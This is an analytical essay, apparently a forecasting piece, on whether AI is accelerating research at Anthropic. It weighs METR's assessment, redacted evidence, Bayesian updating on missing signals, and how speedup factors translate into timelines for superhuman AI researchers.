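A company that is behind can improve faster than the leader, because it can copy published methods, hire people who know them and train on the outputs of the leader's models. This may have helped Anthropic in 2025. Catching up can't easily explain gains beyond the best rival model, though, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the three internal models as better than anything the public has seen.

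Hiring is harder to dismiss. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. By the rule in the first section, doubling the number of equally good researchers would make progress 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so the earlier pace of progress already reflects growth in staff. Hiring can explain faster progress only if staff grew faster than before or the recruits were better. METR had the headcounts, but they are not public.

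Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. That argument works for a single event, whose effect on the pace wears off, but less well for a lasting change. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI has kept up a faster pace since 2024, and coding agents didn't contribute at the start. A year of faster progress at Anthropic is too short to rule out a lasting change of that kind.

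### What AI was doing, and when

Timing is the best test of how much AI contributed to the change in trend. Under the simple formula used earlier, Anthropic's code output implies a researcher uplift of 1.6 in the last quarter of 2025, 2.4 in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.8 in the second. By Greenblatt's rule, research would then be 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 times as fast, respectively. These figures are generous because they count every extra line of code as useful.

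Even so, they imply that AI can't explain a near-doubling in the last months of 2025. Research also takes time to reach a finished model, and dprkay guesses that pretraining methods take three to six months longer than methods for later training. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it thinks AI accounted for most of the extra speed by October 2026.

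The two judgements are compatible, but they require something like one cause fading as another grows while the scores keep rising along a nearly straight line. dprkay proposes a simpler account, in which Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice its old pace. The error bars are wide enough to allow either account.

Anthropic's figures on AI's role in its R&D also point to a late rise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the company's scale, on which AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a short instruction with human oversight. Claude led under 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% by August. It did not work fully autonomously in any area. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. If AI caused any of the acceleration in 2025, it did so as an assistant.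 Anthropic's staff told METR the same about the acceleration in general.

The interviews suggest how faster coding could lead to faster progress. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that some ideas used to go untested because coding each one took a day or two, whereas staff now try many more. This is believable, because researchers would have been least willing to spend that time on ideas they were unsure about. However, one Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation other than AI, but the published version redacts that explanation.

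### How much of the extra speed is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. Readers could easily misread it as meaning that AI makes Anthropic almost 1.9 times as fast or does 80% of the research.

The 80% applies only to the extra speed. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, the pace would be

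1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18

or about 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 1.9/1.18, which is about 1.6. The rest comes from whatever else changed at Anthropic. The table repeats the calculation for other values, since METR is sure of neither number.

| Present pace (old pace = 1) | AI multiplier if AI causes half the extra | If 80% | If all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
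| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

A forecaster who accepts METR's central numbers should use 1.6 for AI's effect, not 1.9. If the all-developer estimate is more accurate, the same 80% gives only 1.3. Uncertainty about the pace matters at least as much as uncertainty about AI's share of it, although people have argued more about the share.

AI's share of a speedup is ambiguous when causes multiply each other. Suppose other changes alone would have made progress 1.18 times as fast, and AI alone 1.61 times. Together they make it 1.9 times as fast. Of the extra 0.9, the other changes alone account for 0.18 and AI alone for 0.61. The remaining 0.11 exists only because both happened, for example because new staff also use AI. AI's share is 80% if we credit that part to AI and 68% if we credit it to the other changes. AI's multiplier is 1.61 either way, so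 it is the better number to ask for.

It also measures only how much AI's help has grown since the earlier period. Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025. If that help made progress 5% faster then, AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the threshold depends on how overall progress compares with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and on whether AI plausibly explains the difference.

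Most of the basis for METR's 80% figure is not public. The public case works partly by elimination: compute didn't cause the acceleration, the effects of one-off events would have worn off, and AI use has grown enormously. Elimination is a weak method when the list of causes may be incomplete, because the effect of any missing cause is attributed to AI. METR's private evidence may be much better. On the public evidence alone, I would not rule out a share as low as half, which gives a multiplier of 1.3.

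### The twelvefold poll

METR gives little weight to the most striking number in the assessment, the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for the company's strongest internal model. The figure came from informal Slack polls in October. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered by clicking an emoji, with little effort or thought. Infobae reports that METR also said a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the company. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and said it had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

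Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claimed multiple of 4 would mean. Taken literally, the claim implies that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but every technical employee doing four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research's writer considered even a multiple of 4 very unlikely. At a multiple of 12, each employee would do more than a normal week's work in four hours.

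By Greenblatt's rule, the uplift of 12 that staff reported would make research about 3.9 times as fast, far more than the 1.6 times that METR's central figures imply. The uplift would have to be about 2.4, a fifth of the reported figure, to make research 1.6 times as fast.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the staff because the AECI trend averages over a year, while the poll concerns a model that had only just become available and could not yet have helped improve any finished model. True uplift in October was probably above the year's average. The rise from 6 to 12 may also be more informative than either number, because a constant exaggeration would cancel out. If uplift really doubled in a few months, research should get about 1.5 times faster with the same chips, and the effect should show up in Anthropic's models during 2027. But the polls may have reached different people each time,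 and the rise could reflect enthusiasm for a new model rather than greater output.

### Beyond well-specified tasks

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader ability is uncertain. This limitation matters especially for self-acceleration, because AI that performs better on tasks with a clear result can write and debug more experiments, but, as Brinsa points out, even a clear result isn't enough for a researcher to know which experiment to run next.

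In terms of the AI Futures Model, the assessment is better evidence about coding and experiment throughput than about research taste. It is a reason to expect full coding automation sooner. But it gives almost no information about m, the rate at which AI's research taste improves as software gets better, and a runaway from taste alone depends on m. A laboratory could double its pace on the AECI without its AI getting better at choosing research directions, as long as people kept choosing well.

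METR looked for the more demanding kind of AI contribution. It found that AI can't yet achieve anything of great importance on its own in the parts of model training that matter most, but researchers saw early signs that this could change soon. The published assessment has no acceleration figures for individual stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains came from pretraining, where feedback is slow and expensive, or from later stages, where many tasks are graded automatically. Gains in pretraining would be better evidence that AI can help with hard research decisions.

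It is also unclear from the past year how long the new pace will last. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. But it says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

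## Updating when evidence is absent or withheld

METR found no serious bottleneck at Anthropic, which could mean that none exists or that METR had no good way to detect one. Evidence about self-acceleration is missing for different reasons, and a forecaster has to know which one applies in each case.

Sometimes evidence is missing because nobody has looked for it. METR compared perceived speed with measured speed in early 2025, for example, but no one has repeated the comparison in the same way with newer tools. Sometimes the test was weak, as with TASTE, whose ten-point margin of error could hide a real improvement between one model and the next. The effect may also need more time to appear. OpenAI's researchers sharply increased their use of AI in October, too late to have much effect on a model released in November. And sometimes a company keeps the evidence private, as Anthropic does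 with its figures on data efficiency.

The absence of a signal is evidence against acceleration only to the extent that acceleration would have produced a signal. If nobody looked for one, the forecast should not change.

### What a missing signal is worth

Bayes' theorem turns that rule into a calculation. Let p be the probability of acceleration before the test, d the chance that the test detects acceleration if it is real, and f the chance of a false alarm if it isn't. Then

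probability after no signal = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose the prior probability of acceleration is 50% and the test has a 5% false positive rate. If the test detects 30% of real cases, it finds nothing in 70% of cases with acceleration and 95% of cases without it. A negative result then lowers the probability of acceleration to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%. If the test detects 90% of real cases, a negative result lowers the probability to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%.

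| Chance of detecting real acceleration | Probability after no signal | Probability after a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

In the top row, the test is as likely to be positive without acceleration as with it, so neither result is evidence about acceleration. A negative result on the 30% test is weak evidence against acceleration, but a positive result would be strong evidence for it because false alarms are rare.

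A test is more likely to detect a large speed-up than a small one. It might catch a tenfold speed-up nearly every time but a doubling less than a third of the time. A finding of no acceleration is therefore hard to use until someone works out how large a speed-up the test would have detected.

### METR's search for faster discovery

In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR gathered public records of discoveries, mostly up to early August 2026, and looked for changes in slope. It chose January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might become visible. It counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI, so unreported AI help could still show up. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

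| Series | Earlier rate | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Vulnerabilities in Microsoft products | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New combinatorics papers | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No change in slope |

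Discovery of security flaws accelerated sharply. Mathematics probably accelerated too, though METR found that harder to measure because the number of papers doesn't show how many discoveries were made. METR saw no clear change in any of seven series in the third group, optimization, which is the closest to AI R&D. The series are the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest for CIFAR-10 (a set of small images), Stockfish, a prize for compressing text, two measures of progress on planning problems, and the best proven limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size.

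The flat results surprised METR, because AI systems had recently set records on several optimization problems at little cost. Spending may explain some of the contrast. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing security flaws, and nobody has put comparable sums into chess programs. The increase in disclosed flaws may also matter less than it appears to. The number of disclosed flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while one database of flaws that attackers have used grew by 10%. Attacks can come months or years after disclosure, though, so that gap may partly close.

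### How much acceleration it could have missed

METR doesn't state the smallest change its study could detect, but some of its figures allow a rough estimate. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, 13 of which have solutions dated between 2019 and 2025. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, just under two a year, about 4% of years would have five or more, so five in a year is a sensible alarm level.

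If the true rate doubled, a year's count would reach five only 32% of the time. If it tripled, the count would reach five 65% of the time. The rate would have to rise 4.3-fold for a year's count to have a 90% chance of reaching five. Green's list is about as likely to detect a doubling as the 30% test in the first table. Since December 2025, people and AI systems have reported solutions to three of the problems, counting one that is half-solved. At the old rate, a year's count would be three or more 28% of the time.

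The best known bound on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices is an even weaker test. Mathematicians improved it six times between 2010 and 2024. The chance of no new record in seven months is 78% at that rate and 61% at twice that rate. Finding none therefore lowers a 50% probability that the rate has doubled only to 44%. Lists of the most famous problems provide even fewer events. In 2026, AI helped settle one of the 18 problems on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list, with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but one event isn't enough to establish a rate.

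Other series have limits unrelated to small numbers. Stockfish's strength is easy to measure because every version plays 20,000 games against the same opponent. If the rate of progress had doubled in January, the program would have been about 29 points stronger than expected by the end of July, a difference that many games would easily reveal. The flat line shows that chess programming hasn't sped up, but it is little evidence about work where people use AI heavily, because only one change to Stockfish credits a language model. Gurobi, which makes software for planning problems, releases a new version once a year. Its series ends with the 2025 release, so it has no measurements from after the breakpoint.

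The breakpoint may also be too late. The NanoGPT speedrun made little progress from January to August 2025, then improved regularly from September. METR thinks unacknowledged help from AI could conceivably have caused some of that improvement. A search for a change in January 2026 would treat the last four months of 2025 as part of the old trend.

The seven flat series are not independent tests, because they all depend on what people publish. Treating them as independent, each with a 30% detection rate, would lower a 50% probability to 11%, which overstates the evidence. AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods to themselves, and they have found some with AI's help. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important piece of Gemini's code by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%. Outsiders also work with weaker tools, because Anthropic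 limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier language models.

For acceleration inside AI companies, a combined detection rate of 20% to 30% seems generous. At that rate, a forecaster who began at 50% should end between 42% and 46%. The study is much better evidence about public optimization work, where a large, widespread change would have been hard to miss.

### The wait between using a model and seeing results

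Even a good test will miss acceleration if its effects have not yet appeared. Suppose a laboratory's staff get a much better model in August. They need three months to turn their extra ideas into tested methods, three more to train and check a new model that uses them, and another two to release it to customers. The first public sign comes in April, and detecting a change in trend takes several more releases.

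Some models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model that appeared to be stronger than its best public one. Such a model can help the company's researchers every day while outsiders are still testing the public one. An evaluator with access to internal models doesn't have to wait for a release, but still has to wait for the research and training that come before it.

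The table uses invented delays, a 50% prior, and the test that detects acceleration 90% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. Until the effect reaches public results, any alarm from the test is false.

| Months since the pace doubled | Chance that the effect is public by now | Probability of acceleration after no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 48% |
| 8 | 50% | 36% |
| 14 | 90% | 16% |

The absence of a signal is almost no evidence against an effect after three months, but strong evidence after 14. A forecaster should write down in advance when a signal ought to appear, because otherwise they can always say later that the effect needs more time. The delay would also hide a stall in AI's contribution. If AI's help stopped growing today, releases based on research already done would keep improving at the faster pace for months.

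### What Anthropic redacted

Waiting won't help if a company has the evidence and withholds it. According to thezvi, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them.

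METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what they hid.

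Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company redacted details of what drives the speed-up because they are commercially sensitive and publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right trade-off. His post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

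According to METR, much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. Other people can't assess it, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach their own conclusions, so they have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks is ideal for questions this important.

The redactions themselves are weak evidence of acceleration, because Anthropic would want to protect its training methods whether AI had sped up research a lot or a little. If it would redact this heavily 95% of the time with a large acceleration and 80% of the time without one, the redactions raise a 50% probability only to 54%. An earlier case fits the company's explanation: in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions hid nothing important to the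 conclusions except where METR had noted it. But that report was about the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside companies, a subject much less useful to a competitor.

### Anthropic's changing position on a twofold threshold

These questions matter in practice because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra explains, under the version in force since July, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's work on AI R&D rather than growth in computing power or another input.

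Anthropic's risk reports describe how close the company is to automating its R&D. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D. METR reviewed the report and found that the evidence didn't support this conclusion. The evidence included a survey, and METR objected to its small sample, its leading design, and Anthropic's decision to count one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

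METR still agreed that the risk was very low, for reasons that Anthropic's report didn't give. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of R&D in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported using it to automate any of those areas since its release. The second reason is an argument from silence, but a fairly good one, with support that the survey's blank answer lacked: many people had access to Opus 4.6, they had months to try, and anyone who succeeded would have had reason to announce it.

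According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's public position in August was that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. That could mean 1.2 times the speed or 1.9 times, which are very different inputs to a forecast. METR had seen a private version of the report and, as quoted by KSL, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

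Anthropic's position then changed quickly. On 26 October it had published its prospectus for a stock-market listing, and in early November it warned in an amended version that it might soon meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording from that point on.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Not met |
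| Early November | Amended prospectus | "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausible that July's models had already crossed it |
| 9 November | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Met, because of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

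Zinner points out that the last two rows can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expectations for its research. The policy allows for this because it covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. But a forecaster who needs today's acceleration factor shouldn't enter 2 based on the filing, which says explicitly that the decision didn't rest on what the company had observed from current models.

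The result also depends on the comparison used. By METR's central numbers, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but only about 1.6 times as fast as they would have without AI. The 1.9 figure nearly meets the policy's test, while 1.6 is well short of the "twice as fast" that Benzinga describes. But the 1.9 figure compares recent progress with an average rate that may have been unusually slow, and the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate.

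Anthropic told investors that it hadn't always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not recognise one in time in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. So even if the company honestly says that such an acceleration hasn't happened yet, its statement can be several months out of date.

### How far to defer to METR

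METR's conclusions deserve more trust where it could check a record, as with training compute, than where it had to weigh ambiguous evidence, as with its estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic also withheld some information from METR that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics.

METR's change of mind is more informative than its final view. METR wrote that a large acceleration would have been surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute. Most of the team still came to believe in one, though some disagreement remained. Suppose, for illustration, that they went from a 20% probability to 75%. Their odds would have risen from 1 to 4 to 3 to 1, so the evidence would have multiplied them by 12. Someone who started at 50% and trusted METR to read the evidence correctly would then move to odds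 of 12 to 1, or 92%.

That factor of 12 includes the public scores on Anthropic's capabilities index. If those scores account for a factor of 3, someone who has already counted them is at 75% and should multiply the odds by only the remaining 4, which again gives 92%. Multiplying by the full 12 would count the public scores twice and give 97%. A reader who thinks METR may have misread the private evidence can use a smaller factor, such as 2 instead of 4, which gives 86%.

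The same caution applies to the size of the acceleration. thezvi takes METR to be hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. The hidden evidence may well be stronger than the public evidence, but METR had already taken it into account in its estimate of about 2 and its range of 1.3 to 3. Raising the estimate above METR's because of the redacted evidence counts that evidence twice. An outsider also shouldn't have a narrower range than METR's without evidence that METR lacked.

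For the middle of the range, someone who reached 1.6 from public figures might give METR's estimate of 2 twice the weight of their own, for an average of just under 1.9. Agreement from others adds little evidence, because McCandlish's conclusions, which mostly match METR's, come from the same company data, and Cotra, who works at METR, reached a similar view from the public version of its report.

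METR is funded by donations, but it depends somewhat on the companies it assesses. It uses the model access they provide for its own research and engineering, and it needs their permission for future assessments. Its record is reassuring, because it rejected Anthropic's reasoning about the February report and said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration.

### Motives to exaggerate and to play down

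Anthropic has reasons to make acceleration look large. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that the listing could value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the business plan is using AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* notes that the June figures on coding speed were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. Evidence of rapid acceleration also strengthens chief executive Dario Amodei's case for slowing the industry.

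The company also has reasons to play down acceleration. Passing a safety threshold invites scrutiny and may oblige it to take costly precautions. Detailed evidence could help competitors, and investors may dislike talk of losing control of the technology. thezvi thinks the prospectus considerably understates the danger. But a company that sells shares can be legally liable for omitting a serious risk as well as for inflating its prospects.

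Since the motives conflict, lowering every figure by a fixed amount makes no sense. A forecaster should ask of each statement how likely the company would have been to make it if the opposite were true. In August, Anthropic said that research had not yet doubled in speed. Suppose the company would say this 95% of the time if it were true, and 40% of the time if research speed had doubled, because the data were ambiguous and waiting was easier. The statement then lowers a 50% probability of a doubling to about 30%. Someone who took it at face value would have lowered the probability to near zero and had to raise it again in November.

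The same calculation applies to claims that make AI look powerful. If Anthropic would publish a striking productivity figure 90% of the time when AI's help was large and 60% of the time when it was modest, seeing the figure raises a 50% probability of large help to 60%. Bad news is often more informative, since a company gains less from inventing it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, credits the August report with revealing a good deal that the company didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming.

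A company's own checks can't settle whether its motives have shaped what it publishes. Before releasing the August report, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it whether the draft omitted, misrepresented or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by acknowledging the conflict of interest. The review may have caught careless omissions. But Anthropic built the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what to do with its answer, so the review would probably have found no problems even if the draft had been slanted.

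## Turning uncertain acceleration into dates and takeoff speeds

A forecaster can turn a range for the acceleration factor into a date with a short calculation, but it requires two more inputs that nobody has measured: how much more AI has to progress, and how the factor will change along the way.

### From a factor to a date

A forecaster first chooses which milestone to predict. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the superhuman AI researcher, which a company has, roughly, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It also includes a later milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, an economist's essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a reason to forecast the two separately, which is that AI has gained most in mathematics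 and coding, where results are easy to check, and those gains may not carry over to most other jobs.

The next step is to estimate the distance to the finishing point, in years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's index before October 2025, so a gap of 90 points is six years. The size of the gap is mostly guesswork. According to *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), one *AI 2027* forecaster put the 80% time horizon a superhuman coder would need at 1.5 months, and another put it at 10 years. The second threshold is 80 times the first, or 6.3 doublings, which would take 3.7 years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

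The forecaster then estimates a range for the factor and judges whether it will stay constant, grow or fade. Adding up the factor over time gives the time that the same progress would have taken at the old pace. AI reaches the finishing point when this total equals the distance.

Suppose the distance is six years of progress at the old pace. At a constant speedup factor of 1.4, covering it takes 6/1.4 = 4.3 years, and at a constant factor of 2 it takes 3 years. If the factor starts at 2 and doubles every year, the first year covers 2.9 years of that progress, and the factor reaches 4. The remaining 3.1 years of progress then take between seven and eight months, for a total of 1.6 years. Counting from December 2026, the three arrival dates are spring 2031, the end of 2029 and summer 2028.

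### The path of the factor

For a factor that starts at a and doubles every year, the time needed to cover a distance of D years is

years needed = log₂(1 + 0.69 × D/a)

The table gives the results for a distance of six years. In the top row, the extra speed (the part of the factor above 1) halves every year.

| Path of the factor | Starts at 1.4 | Starts at 2 | Starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra speed halves every year | 5.4 years | 4.6 years | 3.4 years |
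| Constant | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Doubles every two years | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Doubles every year | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

If the factor starts at 2, the path it follows afterward moves the date AI reaches the finishing point by three years. Raising the starting factor from 1.4 to 3 moves that date by 2.3 years if the factor stays constant, but by only nine months if it doubles every year. A factor of 1.4 that doubles every year gets AI to the finishing point as soon as a constant factor of 3 does. Yet people argue far more about whether today's factor is 1.4 or 2 than about what it will be in 2028.

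A temporary speedup in AI progress permanently brings forward the dates of later milestones. The online post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gives an example in which time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, then return to doubling every seven months. The horizons end up about ten times as long as they would have been, and they reach each later length two years sooner.

The path also depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes, which Toby Ord calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The bottom row of the table assumes that the factor rises smoothly. If it rises only when a new model replaces the old one, once a year, the factor is 2 for the first year and 4 for the second, and a laboratory needs 2 years instead of 1.6 to make the same progress.

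An error in the *AI 2027* model shows how much the assumed path between two speedup estimates can matter. titotal, a computational physicist, ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that it implied a research speedup factor of about 0.6 for 2022. Taken literally, this means AI was slowing research down at the time. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) explains the cause. Lifland had estimated that AI was speeding up research 1.1-fold at the start and would speed it up 8.5-fold once it was a superhuman coder. The code interpolated geometrically between these estimates, so the halfway value was √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

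Lifland had meant to do this only for the extra speed, reasoning that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% is about as hard as going from 20% to 40%. The halfway value should therefore have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Correcting it moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months, although the first and last values stayed the same.

### Linked unknowns and the spread

Since all three inputs are uncertain, forecasters usually run a simulation that draws a value for each input thousands of times and records the resulting dates. In a small example that can be worked by hand, the distance is 3, 6 or 12 years, the starting factor is 1.4, 2 or 3, and the path is fading, constant or doubling every year. Each middle value has a probability of 50%, and the others have 25% each. If the three inputs are independent, the 27 combinations give a median of about 3 years and an 80% interval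 of roughly 1.3 to 6 years.

The factor's size today and how it changes over time probably aren't independent. If AI has better research taste than people think, the factor is more likely to be high today and more likely to grow. Suppose a starting factor of 3 always goes with yearly doubling, 2 with no change, and 1.4 with fading.

| | Independent inputs | Linked factor and path |
|---|---|---|
| Median | About 3 years | 3 years |
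| Chance of finishing within 16 months | 14% | 19% |
| Chance of taking more than 5 years | 19% | 31% |

The link barely changes the median, but it makes both very early and very late dates more likely. Reporting only the median would hide this difference between the two simulations, which would matter a lot to a government that needs two years to prepare or a company about to sign a ten-year lease on a data centre.

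Real forecasts can be even more lopsided. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives Lifland's December 2025 forecast for full coding automation, with a median of mid-2032, a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, and a 10% chance that it won't arrive before 2085. Reporting only the median would leave out both the risk of early arrival and the chance that it takes decades longer.

### Counting a speed-up twice

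A recent trend already reflects whatever help AI gave while the trend was forming. Suppose the forecast's endpoint is ten doublings of the time horizon away. Reaching it takes 70 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, or 36 months at METR's latest pace of one every 3.6 months. A forecaster who divides those 36 months by an acceleration factor of 1.9 gets 19 months, but counts the same speed-up twice.

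A forecaster can use either trend, as long as the acceleration factor is measured relative to the pace in the same period. Progress that would take six years at the old pace takes 1.6 years if the factor starts at 2 and doubles every year. At today's pace, which is twice the old one, the same progress would take three years. The factor relative to today's pace starts at 1, and if it doubles every year, the answer is again 1.6 years.

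titotal accused the *AI 2027* model of a similar mistake. In the version that titotal examined, the forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They then applied a research speed-up on top, so that the curve was "doubly squished". Their supposedly exponential curve also became steeper than exponential once they had added the speed-up.

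*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* defends the stacking by arguing that the time-horizon curve would steepen even if AI did not help with research. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and the curve can reach infinity only by getting steeper. Long tasks also depend more than short ones on planning and noticing mistakes, skills that transfer between tasks better than specialised knowledge does.

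If those reasons are right, the model includes two separate effects and counts each once. But the original forecast also cited the recent drop in doubling time, from seven months to 3.5, as support for a steeper curve. The model would double-count any part of that drop that came from AI's help. In early 2025 the overlap was probably small, because the forecasters put AI's speed-up at only about 1.1. It would be much larger if someone fitted the same curve to 2026 data.

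### Fixing a number that nobody has measured

Little evidence supported the 10% in that curve, but the original model used exactly 10% in every run. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. That would take 90 months at 5% and 30 months at 15%. Fixing such an uncertain number makes a simulation's range of dates far too narrow. Lifland's next version used a range of values for the percentage.

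The 45 months also don't depend on how capable AI is at the start. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035. The forecasters replied that a shorter starting horizon should be paired with a longer first doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That adjustment is sensible, but users of the model would have had to know to make it.

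To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's measurements. Both matched the 11 data points about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. In another set of six curves, each with a plausible rationale, the superhuman coder arrived anywhere from within a year to never.

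The forecasters agreed that many lines fit the data, but argued that people can still base decisions on such models, because the alternative is intuition alone. Fixing every problem found by titotal and another critic, plus a few the forecasters found themselves, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

Later data have ruled out some of the slow curves. The best 80% time horizon was 15 minutes when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Naam cites METR's estimate of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview about a year later. That is a 12-fold increase, while doubling every seven months would have produced a 3- or 4-fold increase. The data still fit both a faster exponential and a curve that keeps getting steeper.

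Leaving an unmeasured quantity out of a model amounts to assuming a value for it. A forecast with no term for AI's future help with AI research implies that this help will stay at its present level, and one with no term for sample efficiency implies that a lack of data will never slow progress. Forecasters who can't estimate such a quantity should run the model with a low value and a high one and report both dates.

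### Superintelligence within a year, or a loop that is too weak

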